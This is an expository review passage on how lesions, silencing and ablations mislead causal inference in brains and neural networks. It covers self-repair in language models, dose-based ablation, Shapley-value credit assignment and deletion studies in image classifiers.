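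Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, report the same conflict in rats and songbirds. Temporary silencing severely degraded the rats' movements and the birds' songs, but both skills recovered spontaneously after permanent lesions of the same areas. In the birds, the silenced area was Nif, which acts on HVC.

Otchy and colleagues traced the conflict in the birds to HVC, which has its own role in producing song. Suddenly silencing Nif disrupted HVC. After a permanent lesion of Nif, this disruption disappeared within days, and the song recovered in parallel. On this account, HVC adjusted its own activity until it could work without input from Nif, and no other region took over Nif's job. The evidence for this adjustment is mainly the timing, and they claim only that the recovery is consistent with this kind of self-regulation.

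Suddenly silencing a region can disrupt other regions, which makes the silenced region look necessary even if it isn't. If researchers wait until after recovery to test, the other regions may have adjusted, and a region that normally contributes can look irrelevant. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, performance often keeps changing long after an inactivation, and the deficits are worst early on.

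### A spare system, or a partner that already has the answer

Eye movement control looks more like a system with a reserve. The superior colliculus and a cortical area called the frontal eye field both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter* reports that permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary deficit in saccades, whereas damage to both causes a lasting one. Each structure can evidently make up for the loss of the other, but the temporary deficit suggests this takes time.

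A spare mechanism also needs something to bring it into use. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, built a model that receives one of five spoken words and has to repeat it. The model can use a preferred system or a less practiced alternative, and a higher level infers which one to rely on. When the researchers completely disconnected the preferred system, the model switched to the alternative. Partial damage to both systems did much more lasting harm over 1,000 trials and made it difficult for the higher level to identify the better system. This result depends on how the researchers designed the switch, but it illustrates how a system with a spare can cope better with a complete failure than with an ambiguous one.

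In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied a much faster recovery. They recorded from the premotor cortex of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neuronal activity in both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. Models can sustain such activity with positive feedback, but the same feedback can make them sensitive to disturbance, so one might expect the activity to be fragile.

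Li and colleagues found that the activity was robust when they silenced a large part of one hemisphere. According to Hu and colleagues, the silencing displaced the activity, which quickly returned to its normal pattern once the silencing ended. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay.

The results suggest that either hemisphere can hold the plan, and that the connections between them let one restore it in the other. Silencing one hemisphere didn't destroy the plan in both, which suggests that neither constantly needs the other. The plan didn't recover after both were silenced, which suggests that a hemisphere can't rebuild it alone. The recovery after silencing one hemisphere is too fast for relearning. It also isn't a reserve switching on, because the second hemisphere already held the plan before the experimenters silenced the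 first, just as Billy's rock was already flying towards the bottle.

### Compensation without any change in connections

*Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) uses a model to show how neurons could compensate immediately for the loss of others, without spare neurons or relearning. In the simplest example, two neurons represent a signal by the sum of their firing rates. Each fires 150 times per second, so a downstream area reads a signal of 300. If one neuron dies and the other keeps firing at the same rate, the reading drops to 150.

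The model prevents this through mutual inhibition. The signal excites both neurons, and each neuron's spikes inhibit the other. A neuron fires whenever the reading falls too far below the signal. When neuron 1 dies, neuron 2 no longer receives its inhibition, so it fires 300 times per second and restores the reading. No connection has changed, and neuron 2 still follows the same rule.

If firing carries no penalty, that rule amounts to r₂ = 300 − r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the two firing rates. Holding neuron 1 at 75 spikes per second would make neuron 2 fire at 225, and driving neuron 1 up to 200 would reduce neuron 2 to 100. An experimenter who compared only the intact and damaged circuits would see neuron 2 double its rate and might mistake it for a reserve that had switched on.

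More generally, Barrett and colleagues define the best firing rates as those that minimize

(x − x̂)² + βC(r)

where x is the signal, x̂ is the reading, C(r) is the cost of firing, and β is the weight given to that cost. Suppose the cost is r₁² + r₂² and β is 0.1. Each neuron then fires at about 143, which gives a reading of 286. After one dies, the other rises to 273. Compensation is therefore almost complete, but a precise measurement would reveal a loss of about 5 percent.

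The same principle worked in a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons. The network still represented its signal accurately, with the same readout weights, after losing 75 percent of its excitatory neurons and then 75 percent of its inhibitory ones. With fewer excitatory neurons, the inhibitory neurons received less input and sent less inhibition back, so the remaining excitatory neurons fired more.

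This mechanism has a limit. Another network used 32 neurons to represent two signals at once. It still worked after losing a quarter of them, but after it lost half, its reading of one signal failed part of the time. The lost neurons included all those that could push the reading in one direction, and the remaining neurons couldn't replace them because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. When the researchers removed neurons at random, the network withstood much larger losses.

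Barrett and colleagues show that their principle can explain how silencing some neurons changes the tuning of others in several real circuits, including the visual cortex. But a match between predicted and measured tuning doesn't establish that these circuits minimize this particular cost function, or that they always compensate instantly.

### Does compensation undermine causal inference?

Interventions are easiest to interpret if changing one part of a system doesn't change the rules for the other parts. Woodward calls this property modularity. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, illustrates it with a mousetrap. The catch and holding bar determine the hammer's starting position, which, together with the strength of the spring, determines how hard the hammer strikes. If someone pulls the hammer back by hand, the catch and bar no longer determine its position, but the force of the blow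 still depends on that position and the spring in the same way.

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that robust biological systems often lack modularity. Her evidence came from experiments that disable, or "knock out", a gene. She wrote that up to 30 percent of knockouts have little or no evident effect on the animal, although other estimates are 10 to 15 percent. If the gene has a backup copy, researchers can knock out both. Mitchell was more concerned with gene networks that reorganize after the loss, so that the remaining genes interact in new ways. Intervening on such a network changes the relations the researcher wants to measure. She concluded that biology needs new accounts of causation and new methods.

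Boone replies that some of these missing effects are just undiscovered. Mice without a particular receptor seemed normal until a swimming test showed that their coats held nearly twice as much water as those of other mice.

Boone's main reply concerns systems that really are robust, often through feedback. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, because its nervous system still controls the other legs as if it had all eight. It then adjusts its gait. Just after the loss, a researcher can still measure what each remaining leg contributes. The later changes are effects of the loss, which modularity allows. Modularity only rules out changes in other relations that the intervention didn't cause through the part it targeted.

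Boone's best evidence comes from a 2005 study by Swensen and Bean of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. Sodium flowing into the cell helps sustain a burst, and potassium flowing out opposes it. When Swensen and Bean partly blocked the sodium channels with a fast-acting drug, the cells kept bursting. The weaker sodium current changed the shape of the cells' electrical spikes, which cut the potassium currents by about half.

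A toy version shows why this doesn't violate modularity. Suppose the potassium current K is one unit smaller than the sodium current S, so K = S − 1, and the cell bursts if the net inward current, S − K, is 1. With S at 10, K is 9. If the drug reduces S to 6, K falls to 5 and the net current is still 1. Both equations hold throughout. If the experimenter reduces S to 6 but holds K at 9, the net current becomes −3 and the burst stops, showing that the burst depended on sodium.

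Swensen and Bean also studied mice that lacked the gene for one type of sodium channel. Their Purkinje cells still burst, but for a different reason. The calcium current had increased, and potassium channels had become less responsive to calcium. So the same type of cell can compensate within moments through a fixed response and over a longer period by remodeling itself.

In the knockout mice, the relation between calcium and potassium changed, as Mitchell's argument predicts. Boone treats the change as an effect of the knockout, which preserves modularity as a principle, but concedes that systems with feedback can appear to violate modularity over longer periods. Mitchell's practical warning still holds for a researcher who examines only the knockout mice.

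### One forward pass through a network

Neither argument transfers directly to a language model's forward pass, the computation of its scores for one next token. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so there is no feedback. The model's output becomes part of its input only when it computes the following token. The weights also stay fixed, so overwriting one head's activity changes the input to later components but not the function each one computes. Modularity therefore holds for heads and MLPs by construction, and the network can't reorganize as Mitchell's gene networks do.

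Modularity may still seem to fail if researchers describe components too simply. They might say that a head "adds 0.3 to the margin", then find that it adds 0.8 after they remove another head. The head still computes the same function, but 0.3 described its output for only one input.

Ablating part of a network is most like suddenly silencing part of a brain. The later layers may receive activity unlike any they received in training, and they have no time to adjust. Researchers could train the damaged network further and watch it relearn, but they would then be studying a network with different weights.

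Boone also discusses systems without loops, where a cause can seem to have no effect because two of its paths cancel out. For example, fish contains omega-3 fatty acids and mercury. If the fatty acids lowered the risk of dementia by exactly as much as the mercury raised it, eating fish would have no overall effect on that risk. Methods for inferring causes from statistics usually assume that exact cancellation is so unlikely that it can be ignored. Boone suggests it may be common in robust systems.

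Partial cancellation alone can make a network appear to repair itself during a forward pass. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin, and a later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.4. If a researcher ablates the head, the MLP's subtraction disappears too, and the margin falls by only 0.6. A researcher who expected it to fall by 1.0 may conclude that the network repaired 0.4 of the damage.

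A network can't relearn during a forward pass, but it could compensate through either a spare mechanism or a fixed response to changed input. Both would be fixed functions stored in the weights, so they differ only in how their output depends on the main signal. A spare stays at its resting level until the main signal becomes weak enough, then switches on. A balancing component responds to every change in the signal, including small ones in an undamaged network.

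### Self-repair, 2022 to 2024

Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace its history and offer their own explanation. In the first well-known case, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in sentences like the one about the drink. When they ablated the name mover heads, a backup head engaged, and other heads that normally suppress the correct name suppressed it less. The compensation therefore seemed to involve both a reserve switching on and existing suppression weakening.

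In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found that late MLPs normally erase some of the support for the model's top token. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the token the model is currently predicting, and suppresses it less when an ablation weakens that prediction.

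In the most systematic study of self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of it to LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation shrinks that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution to the margin grows by 11 percent, even though no component has responded. Another part came from a few neurons in late MLPs that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when the head is ablated. The amount of self-repair varied between inputs, and they concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

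Ahmad and colleagues argue that these studies couldn't have found a general rule, because each compared an intact network with one that had lost a component. Two points aren't enough to tell a switch from a gradual response. The studies also relied on a measure called direct logit attribution, which uses the network's final step to convert a component's output directly into logits, ignoring the component's effects through later layers. The measure is less reliable in layers further from the network's output, which may be why researchers had found compensating components only in late layers.

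### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They built pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept the 478 to 598 pairs that each model judged correctly. They measured the margin by which each model favored the right verdict.

They then looked for the neurons that carried the verdict and found one or two "core" neurons with a large effect in each model. When they replaced the core's activity with its activity on the opposite statement, the models lost 52.7 to 56.6 percent of their margin, but all four still gave the right answer on average. An experimenter who recorded only the verdict might have missed neurons that accounted for more than half of the margin.

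To study compensation, the researchers varied the core's signal in steps. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. If v is the value that the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint, and Δ is the partner's activity minus the original activity, the dose is

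λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, which reverses the signal.

Ordinary ablations also have a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. The dose also varies under mean ablation. If the neuron's average over many statements is 4, the dose is 0 for this pair but −1 for a true statement with an activity of 5 whose false partner has an activity of 4.

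The researchers measured how other parts of the network responded to each dose. They studied directions, such as the output of a single neuron or of one channel in an attention head, and used the weights alone to choose ones that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. To measure a direction's contribution E, they held the core at a given dose, replaced the direction's activity with its value on the partner statement under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. E is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

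The proposed law is

E = own + γλ

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about truth, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. If γ is negative, the direction is a "counterweight", which becomes more supportive as the core weakens. If γ is positive, it is a "relay", which passes on the core's signal.

The table compares a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 to a hypothetical spare that switches on when the dose falls below 0.25.

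| Dose | Counterweight | Spare with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The counterweight and the spare are identical at doses 1 and 0. Each goes from opposing the verdict to supporting it, so a standard ablation makes the counterweight look like a recruited backup. They differ clearly at a dose of 0.5, where the counterweight has already lost most of its opposition and the spare hasn't changed.

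A counterweight opposes the core but does not necessarily oppose the verdict. For example, if own were 2 instead of 0.5, the direction would contribute +0.5 in a normal run and +2 with the signal removed.

### How well the line fits

The core could affect 81 directions, and 68 of them had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. When Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 directions follow the law, they mean that γ was reliably nonzero. This is weak evidence for a straight line, because the spare in the table would also have a nonzero slope.

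The stronger evidence comes from held-out doses. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at 0.5 and −0.5, where a switch and a line should differ most clearly. The median error was at most 9 percent of the direction's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This accuracy required separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing the average.

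These results count against an abrupt switch in most of the directions tested. They don't prove that the response is exactly linear, since the test doses lay between the fitted ones and another smooth curve might fit equally well. The researchers claim the law only for doses from −1 to 1, the range of activity that occurs naturally in each pair. The responses level off beyond a full reversal.

This restriction weakens Ahmad and colleagues' account of earlier ablation studies. They are right that a standard ablation has a dose, but as zero ablation shows, that dose can easily fall outside the natural range, especially when a pair's two activities are close together. The fitted line doesn't establish what happens at such a dose, so the law may predict the wrong size of response.

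The four counterweights they feature also differ greatly in size. The table gives each one's contribution, summed over the true and false statements, and the margin the model lost when the researchers reversed the core.

| Model | Margin lost | Counterweight at dose 1 | Counterweight at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.1 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemma | 5.1 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen | 10.3 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
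| Mistral | 6.6 | −1.5 | +0.07 |

Llama's counterweight follows the pattern but is tiny compared with the loss. Qwen's is large, but it still opposes the right verdict even when the core is fully reversed, and supports it only at a dose of −3, far outside the natural range. Mistral's is close to zero at a dose of −1 and clearly supports both verdicts only beyond that. Within the natural range, therefore, compensation in Qwen and Mistral is mostly the counterweight opposing the right verdict less strongly.

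Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict the strength of the response from the weights. In all four models, directions whose weights for reading the residual stream aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger γ, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any ablation. But alignment doesn't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts a direction's effect in the normal run about as well as it predicts γ.

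In the cases tested, LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's results, because they removed components, which can shrink the residual stream. This experiment instead swapped a neuron's activity for another natural value, which need not shrink it in the same way.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method could test ten attention heads. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, which suggests that at least some of the backups were already responding to the name movers before anything was removed. The other three heads remain unexplained. Removing the name movers and backups together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but this doesn't show that the backups are spares, because components already in balance can produce the same result. When a head adds 1.0 and the MLP subtracts 0.4 in response,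 removing the head lowers the total by 0.6 and removing the MLP raises it by 0.4, so the separate effects sum to a drop of 0.2. Removing both lowers the total by 0.6.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues present their law as one, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. Apart from the name task, it covers only one kind of question, answered with a single word, and directions chosen because their output relates to truth. Backups might work differently when a model writes a paragraph, or when an ablation makes a later head attend to a different word. In a network with fixed weights, the capacity to compensate always exists before the damage. Whether it acts as a steady counterweight or a sudden switch has to be measured for each component, at more than two doses.

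## Removing several parts at once and dividing the credit

Removing GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups together does more damage than the separate removals would suggest. But a second removal can undo some of the damage from the first. In 1966, James Sprague reported that cats with a large lesion at the back of the cortex on one side could not see in the opposite half of their visual field. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes how he partly restored their sight by either removing the superior colliculus on the side opposite the first lesion or cutting the fibers that connect the two colliculi.

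Suppose the first lesion is in the left cortex, so the cat doesn't respond to objects on its right. Sprague hypothesized that the left colliculus could still guide the cat towards them, but that the other side of the brain inhibited it. The second lesion removed that inhibition. According to *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments*, the imbalance arises mainly through fibers from the substantia nigra that cross between the colliculi.

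An experimenter who made only the first lesion would conclude that cats need the left cortex to respond to objects on the right. The second lesion shows that they need it much less when the inhibition is gone.

After damage to the visual cortex, the effect of a second lesion depends heavily on which colliculus it removes. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which Mohler and Wurtz damaged the primary visual cortex, the colliculus, or both. Damage to the cortex alone left animals blind in part of the visual field, but they recovered over a month or two. Damage to the colliculus alone didn't affect detection. When the lesions covered the parts of both structures that serve the same area of the visual field, the animals became completely blind there. Neither lesion alone would have revealed that the colliculus can support detection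 after the cortex is lost.

### Two ways to read a word

People may have a similar reserve for reading. In *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, Sajid and colleagues point out that a reader can say a regularly spelled word either by recognizing it whole or by converting its letters to sounds. If a lesion disables whole-word recognition, the reader can still sound out "mint". The ability to read such words may therefore survive damage to either system alone, but damage to both abolishes it. Sajid and colleagues use degeneracy to explain why two lesions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

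A researcher may not need a second lesion to detect damage to one of these systems. Readers have to recognize "yacht" because its pronunciation doesn't follow the usual spelling rules, but they need those rules to sound out an invented word such as "mave". Testing a patient on both kinds of word would show which system the patient has lost.

The two systems probably share some parts. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a brain-imaging study in which Kherif and colleagues found four patterns of activity among people who read equally well. Everyone activated the motor cortex, presumably to control speech, and an area associated with recognizing words, but activity elsewhere varied, especially in the frontal cortex. A lesion in a shared area might impair reading by itself. The same lesion elsewhere could affect one reader and not another because, as *Interpreting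 and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* notes, how much people use each system depends on how they learned to read and what they have practiced.

### The Shapley value

Removing either of two parts may do nothing, even though removing both abolishes a function. To measure how much each part contributes in such cases, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their paper, *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, calls the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

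Imagine building the system from nothing by adding its parts in a random order. Each part changes the performance by some amount when it joins. Its credit is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here n is the number of parts, R is one of the n! orders, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before part i in that order. The function v(S) is the system's performance when the parts in S are intact and the others are missing.

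Suppose a network produces an output whenever at least two of three parts are active, and all three are active. Removing any one part changes nothing, because the other two are enough. If we instead start with none of the parts and add them one at a time, the output always appears when we add the second. Each part is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

Accounting for the Sprague effect requires negative credits. In a simplified version, part A is the left cortex, part B is the right colliculus, and the function is responding to objects on the right.

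| Intact parts | Performance |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A alone | 1 |
| B alone | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

If A joins first, neither part changes the performance. If B joins first, performance falls from 1 to 0, and A then restores it. A's credit is therefore (0 + 1)/2 = +1/2, and B's is (−1 + 0)/2 = −1/2. Single lesions would suggest that A is necessary and B does nothing, but B's negative credit reflects the harm it does when A is missing.

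The credits always add up to the intact system's performance minus its performance with every part removed. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) assumes that a system with no parts scores zero, so the credits add up to the full performance. The Sprague-like pair breaks this assumption because it works with both parts removed, and its credits add up to zero.

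The Shapley value also gives equal credit to interchangeable parts and no credit to a part that never changes performance. These properties make it a fair way to divide credit, but they don't guarantee that a part with more credit matters more in normal operation.

In the hundred-component network, credits based on the margin give the same information as the single removals. But if we measure whether the network answers A and leave the forty opponents in place, each of the sixty supporters gets a credit of 1/60, even though removing any one of them doesn't change the answer.

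### Dividing credit among neurons and genes

Kaufman and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which researchers had killed neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with a laser and tested how well the worms found four chemical attractants. Eight pairs of sensory neurons allow 256 combinations of lesions, but the researchers had tested only 31, so Kaufman and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the others. The model explained 65 to 80 percent of the variation in results they had withheld from it, depending on the attractant.

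One pair of neurons, ASE, received the most credit for all four attractants. Another pair, ASH, received negative credit, which fits other evidence that it helps worms avoid toxins. Credit was spread more evenly for finding serotonin than for finding the other chemicals, so causation in the same set of neurons can look more or less diffuse depending on the task. These credits were calculated mostly from predicted results. Errors in the predictions tend to cancel in the average unless the model is biased in one direction.

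The same paper includes an analysis of five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. Kaufman and colleagues reduced the results to a formula for survival relative to normal yeast:

survival = w(0.26x + 0.17y + 0.12z + 0.20xy + 0.15xz + 0.10yz)

Each letter is 1 if a gene is working and 0 if it is knocked out (w is *RAD18*, x is *REV3*, y is *RAD24* and z is *ELG1*). According to the formula, knocking out w reduces survival by 1.00, x by 0.61, y by 0.47 and z by 0.37. These losses add up to 2.45, although survival is only 1.00 with all four genes working. A term such as 0.20xy, which requires w, x and y, disappears if any of the three is missing, so adding up the losses counts it three times. The Shapley value divides the term equally among the three genes. The four credits are about 0.43, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14, which add up to 1 apart from rounding.

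The formula is more informative than the credits because it shows which genes work together. But it leaves out the fifth gene, *CTF18*, which had 4 percent of the credit in the full analysis. That gene's contribution was spread over many terms, each too small to keep. A compact explanation can therefore omit a real cause whose effects are diffuse.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor raised the question of whether joint lesions would work better than single ones. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two in a network of just 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays *Space Invaders*. Twelve input neurons received a compressed version of two successive screens, and six output neurons represented the possible actions. A program evolved both the wiring and the connection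 strengths. The network scored an average of 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

They first removed each neuron and connection individually. Testing every combination of the 51 connections would have required more than two quadrillion experiments, so they sampled 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This gave about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

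| Part | Effect when removed alone | Credit from joint lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Little or none | Highest of any neuron |
| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Largest loss of any connection | Highest of any connection |
| Connection from input −4 to neuron 0 | Little or none | Large and negative |

The results of the single lesions seem contradictory. Removing neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did almost no damage.

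Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing the self-connection makes neuron 0 so active that the network keeps selecting "no action", and the score collapses. Removing the connection from input −4 as well keeps neuron 0 quiet, and the score recovers. This is the Sprague-like pair again, with the self-connection as A and the input connection as B. The network's weights were fixed, so the recovery did not involve relearning.

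Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to reduce the score most. The credits from joint lesions showed no such relation, so the agreement between the two single-lesion measures could mislead researchers into thinking they had found the important parts.

They concluded that single lesions can give a biased picture even of a very small network, and that neuroscientists should use them more to test specific hypotheses than to map functions. Their evidence for the interaction between the two connections is strong because they traced how it works. The high credit for neuron 0 is harder to interpret. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network did almost nothing, so most of its credit must come from networks that had lost other neurons as well. It may not be the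 most important neuron in normal play.

### What the average leaves out

When parts are added in random order, each part is equally likely to join at any point. In a network of 19 neurons, lesioning one neuron while the others are intact therefore accounts for only one nineteenth of the weight in that neuron's credit. More than half of the weight comes from networks that already lack at least nine of the other 18 neurons. Such heavy damage can push the remaining neurons far outside their normal range of activity, in which case the credit partly measures what a neuron does in a badly damaged network.

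Larger systems also have far too many combinations of parts to test them all. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 experiments, and testing every set of three would take 487,344. These tests are feasible and keep the network close to its normal state, but they would miss any effect that appears only when four or more heads are removed.

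Sampling makes it practical to test larger combinations, but it introduces error. In the hundred-component network, with the opponents left in place, exactly one of the sixty identical supporters switches the answer to A in each random order. With 1,000 sampled orders, each supporter should do this about 17 times, but by chance some will do it about 8 times and others about 27. The supporter with the most credit would then appear about three times as important as the one with the least, though they are identical.

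Researchers can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping parts. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* divides the brains of stroke patients into 16 regions. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* uses 11 bundles of nerve fibers and treats the rest of the brain as a twelfth part. But grouping can change the credit of parts outside the group. If we merge two of the three voters into one part, that part can produce the output alone. It gets all the credit, and the third voter's credit falls from 1/3 to zero.

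A credit of zero doesn't prove that a part has no effect, either. In *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing*, silencing a frontal area on one side of a rodent's brain biased its responses in a visual task, and silencing the area on both sides canceled the bias. The researchers attribute the bias to an imbalance between the hemispheres, though they acknowledge that other areas might have helped to cancel it. Suppose we score unbiased behavior as 1 and biased behavior as 0. The score is 1 with both sides intact or both silenced, and 0 with only one intact. If we start with both sides silenced, restoring the first lowers the score by 1 and restoring the second raises it by 1. Averaged over both orders, each side's credit is zero, even though silencing either one alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.

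Even a correct credit doesn't identify a mechanism. In the earlier example of self-repair, a head adds 1.0 to the margin and an MLP responds by subtracting 0.4. The head contributes 1.0 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, so its credit is 0.8. The MLP contributes 0 if it is added first and −0.4 if it is added second, so its credit is −0.2. A head that always adds 0.8 and an MLP that always subtracts 0.2 would get the same credits and produce the same margin when both are present, even though this MLP doesn't respond to the head.

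Fakhar and Hilgetag used an extension of the method that can distinguish these cases. It takes the credit of two parts treated as one and subtracts the credit each part has when the other is missing. This gives 0.6 − 1.0 − 0 = −0.4 for the responding MLP and 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0 for the independent one. In their network, the self-connection and the input connection had by far the strongest positive interaction. This analysis takes more computation, so they sampled only 100 orders. They also chose an arbitrary cutoff for which interactions to examine further.

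### Separating what a part does from the shock of losing it

Joint removals also disturb a network more than single ones, and some of the extra damage may be unrelated to what the removed parts compute. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in a family of image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. These networks contain both attention blocks, like those in a transformer, and Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a running internal state.

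Mean ablation adds a disturbance equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. Kousar and Zia compared this with a control that added the same numbers in the same place but shuffled them among the output's channels, so (3, −1, 0) might become (0, 3, −1). The shuffled disturbance is the same size but no longer matches what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the extra damage depends on the content of the block's output.

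For single blocks in the smallest model, replacing a block had almost the same effect as the shuffled disturbance. Replacing the block that ranked first by ablation reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled disturbance reduced it by 1.29. The block's rank therefore mostly reflects how sensitive the network is to any disturbance at that point.

The control can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small, a classifier with only attention blocks, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls. Removing single MambaVision blocks also did little damage of any kind, which limits how large the difference between an ablation and its control could be. Relative to the damage, content mattered about as much in the smallest MambaVision model as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

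Joint removals gave a very different result. Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type at once and compared this with shuffled disturbances to the same blocks. Disturbances that point in the same direction add up to a larger total than disturbances that point in unrelated directions, so Kousar and Zia also ran a version that preserved this alignment by applying the same shuffle to each block's channels. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy losses in percentage points.

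| Blocks removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Joint loss with aligned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Across three sizes of model, removing a whole group of blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. For the aligned controls, the same ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5. What the blocks compute therefore matters far more when a whole group is missing. The evidence from pairs was weaker, because the aligned controls accounted for nearly all the extra damage in three of the four most strongly interacting pairs in the smallest model.

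Given these controls, a ratio above 1 in a joint ablation study isn't enough to show that a network has backups. For GPT-2 small's name movers and backups, the same ratio was 1.9, which is within the range that Kousar and Zia got from shuffled disturbances. The networks and measures differ, so this doesn't explain away the GPT-2 result.

Kousar and Zia describe the excess damage from removing whole groups as evidence of compensation. Surplus votes could also cause it, because accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, as with the chosen answer in the hundred-component network.

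## How diffuse causation is in trained networks

The hundred-component network has diffuse causes by design, but training could produce networks in which a few components cause most of the behavior. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by deleting units from image classifiers.

### Deleting units from image classifiers

The researchers used three networks. One recognized handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs into ten classes, and one recognized objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A unit was a single neuron in the digit network and a filter applied across the whole image in the other two. The researchers deleted a unit by fixing its activity at zero. They had also tried fixing it at its mean, which did more damage.

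They then compared the damage from deleting each unit with the unit's selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage deleting it caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.10 in the digit network and −0.43 in the ten-class network, where early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relation. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting others. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) told general readers that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing activity.

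Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that tolerated deletion better tended to generalize better, meaning that they classified new images more accurately. They deleted more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number deleted. Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, than in networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labeled photographs, the five that generalized best also tolerated deletion better than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

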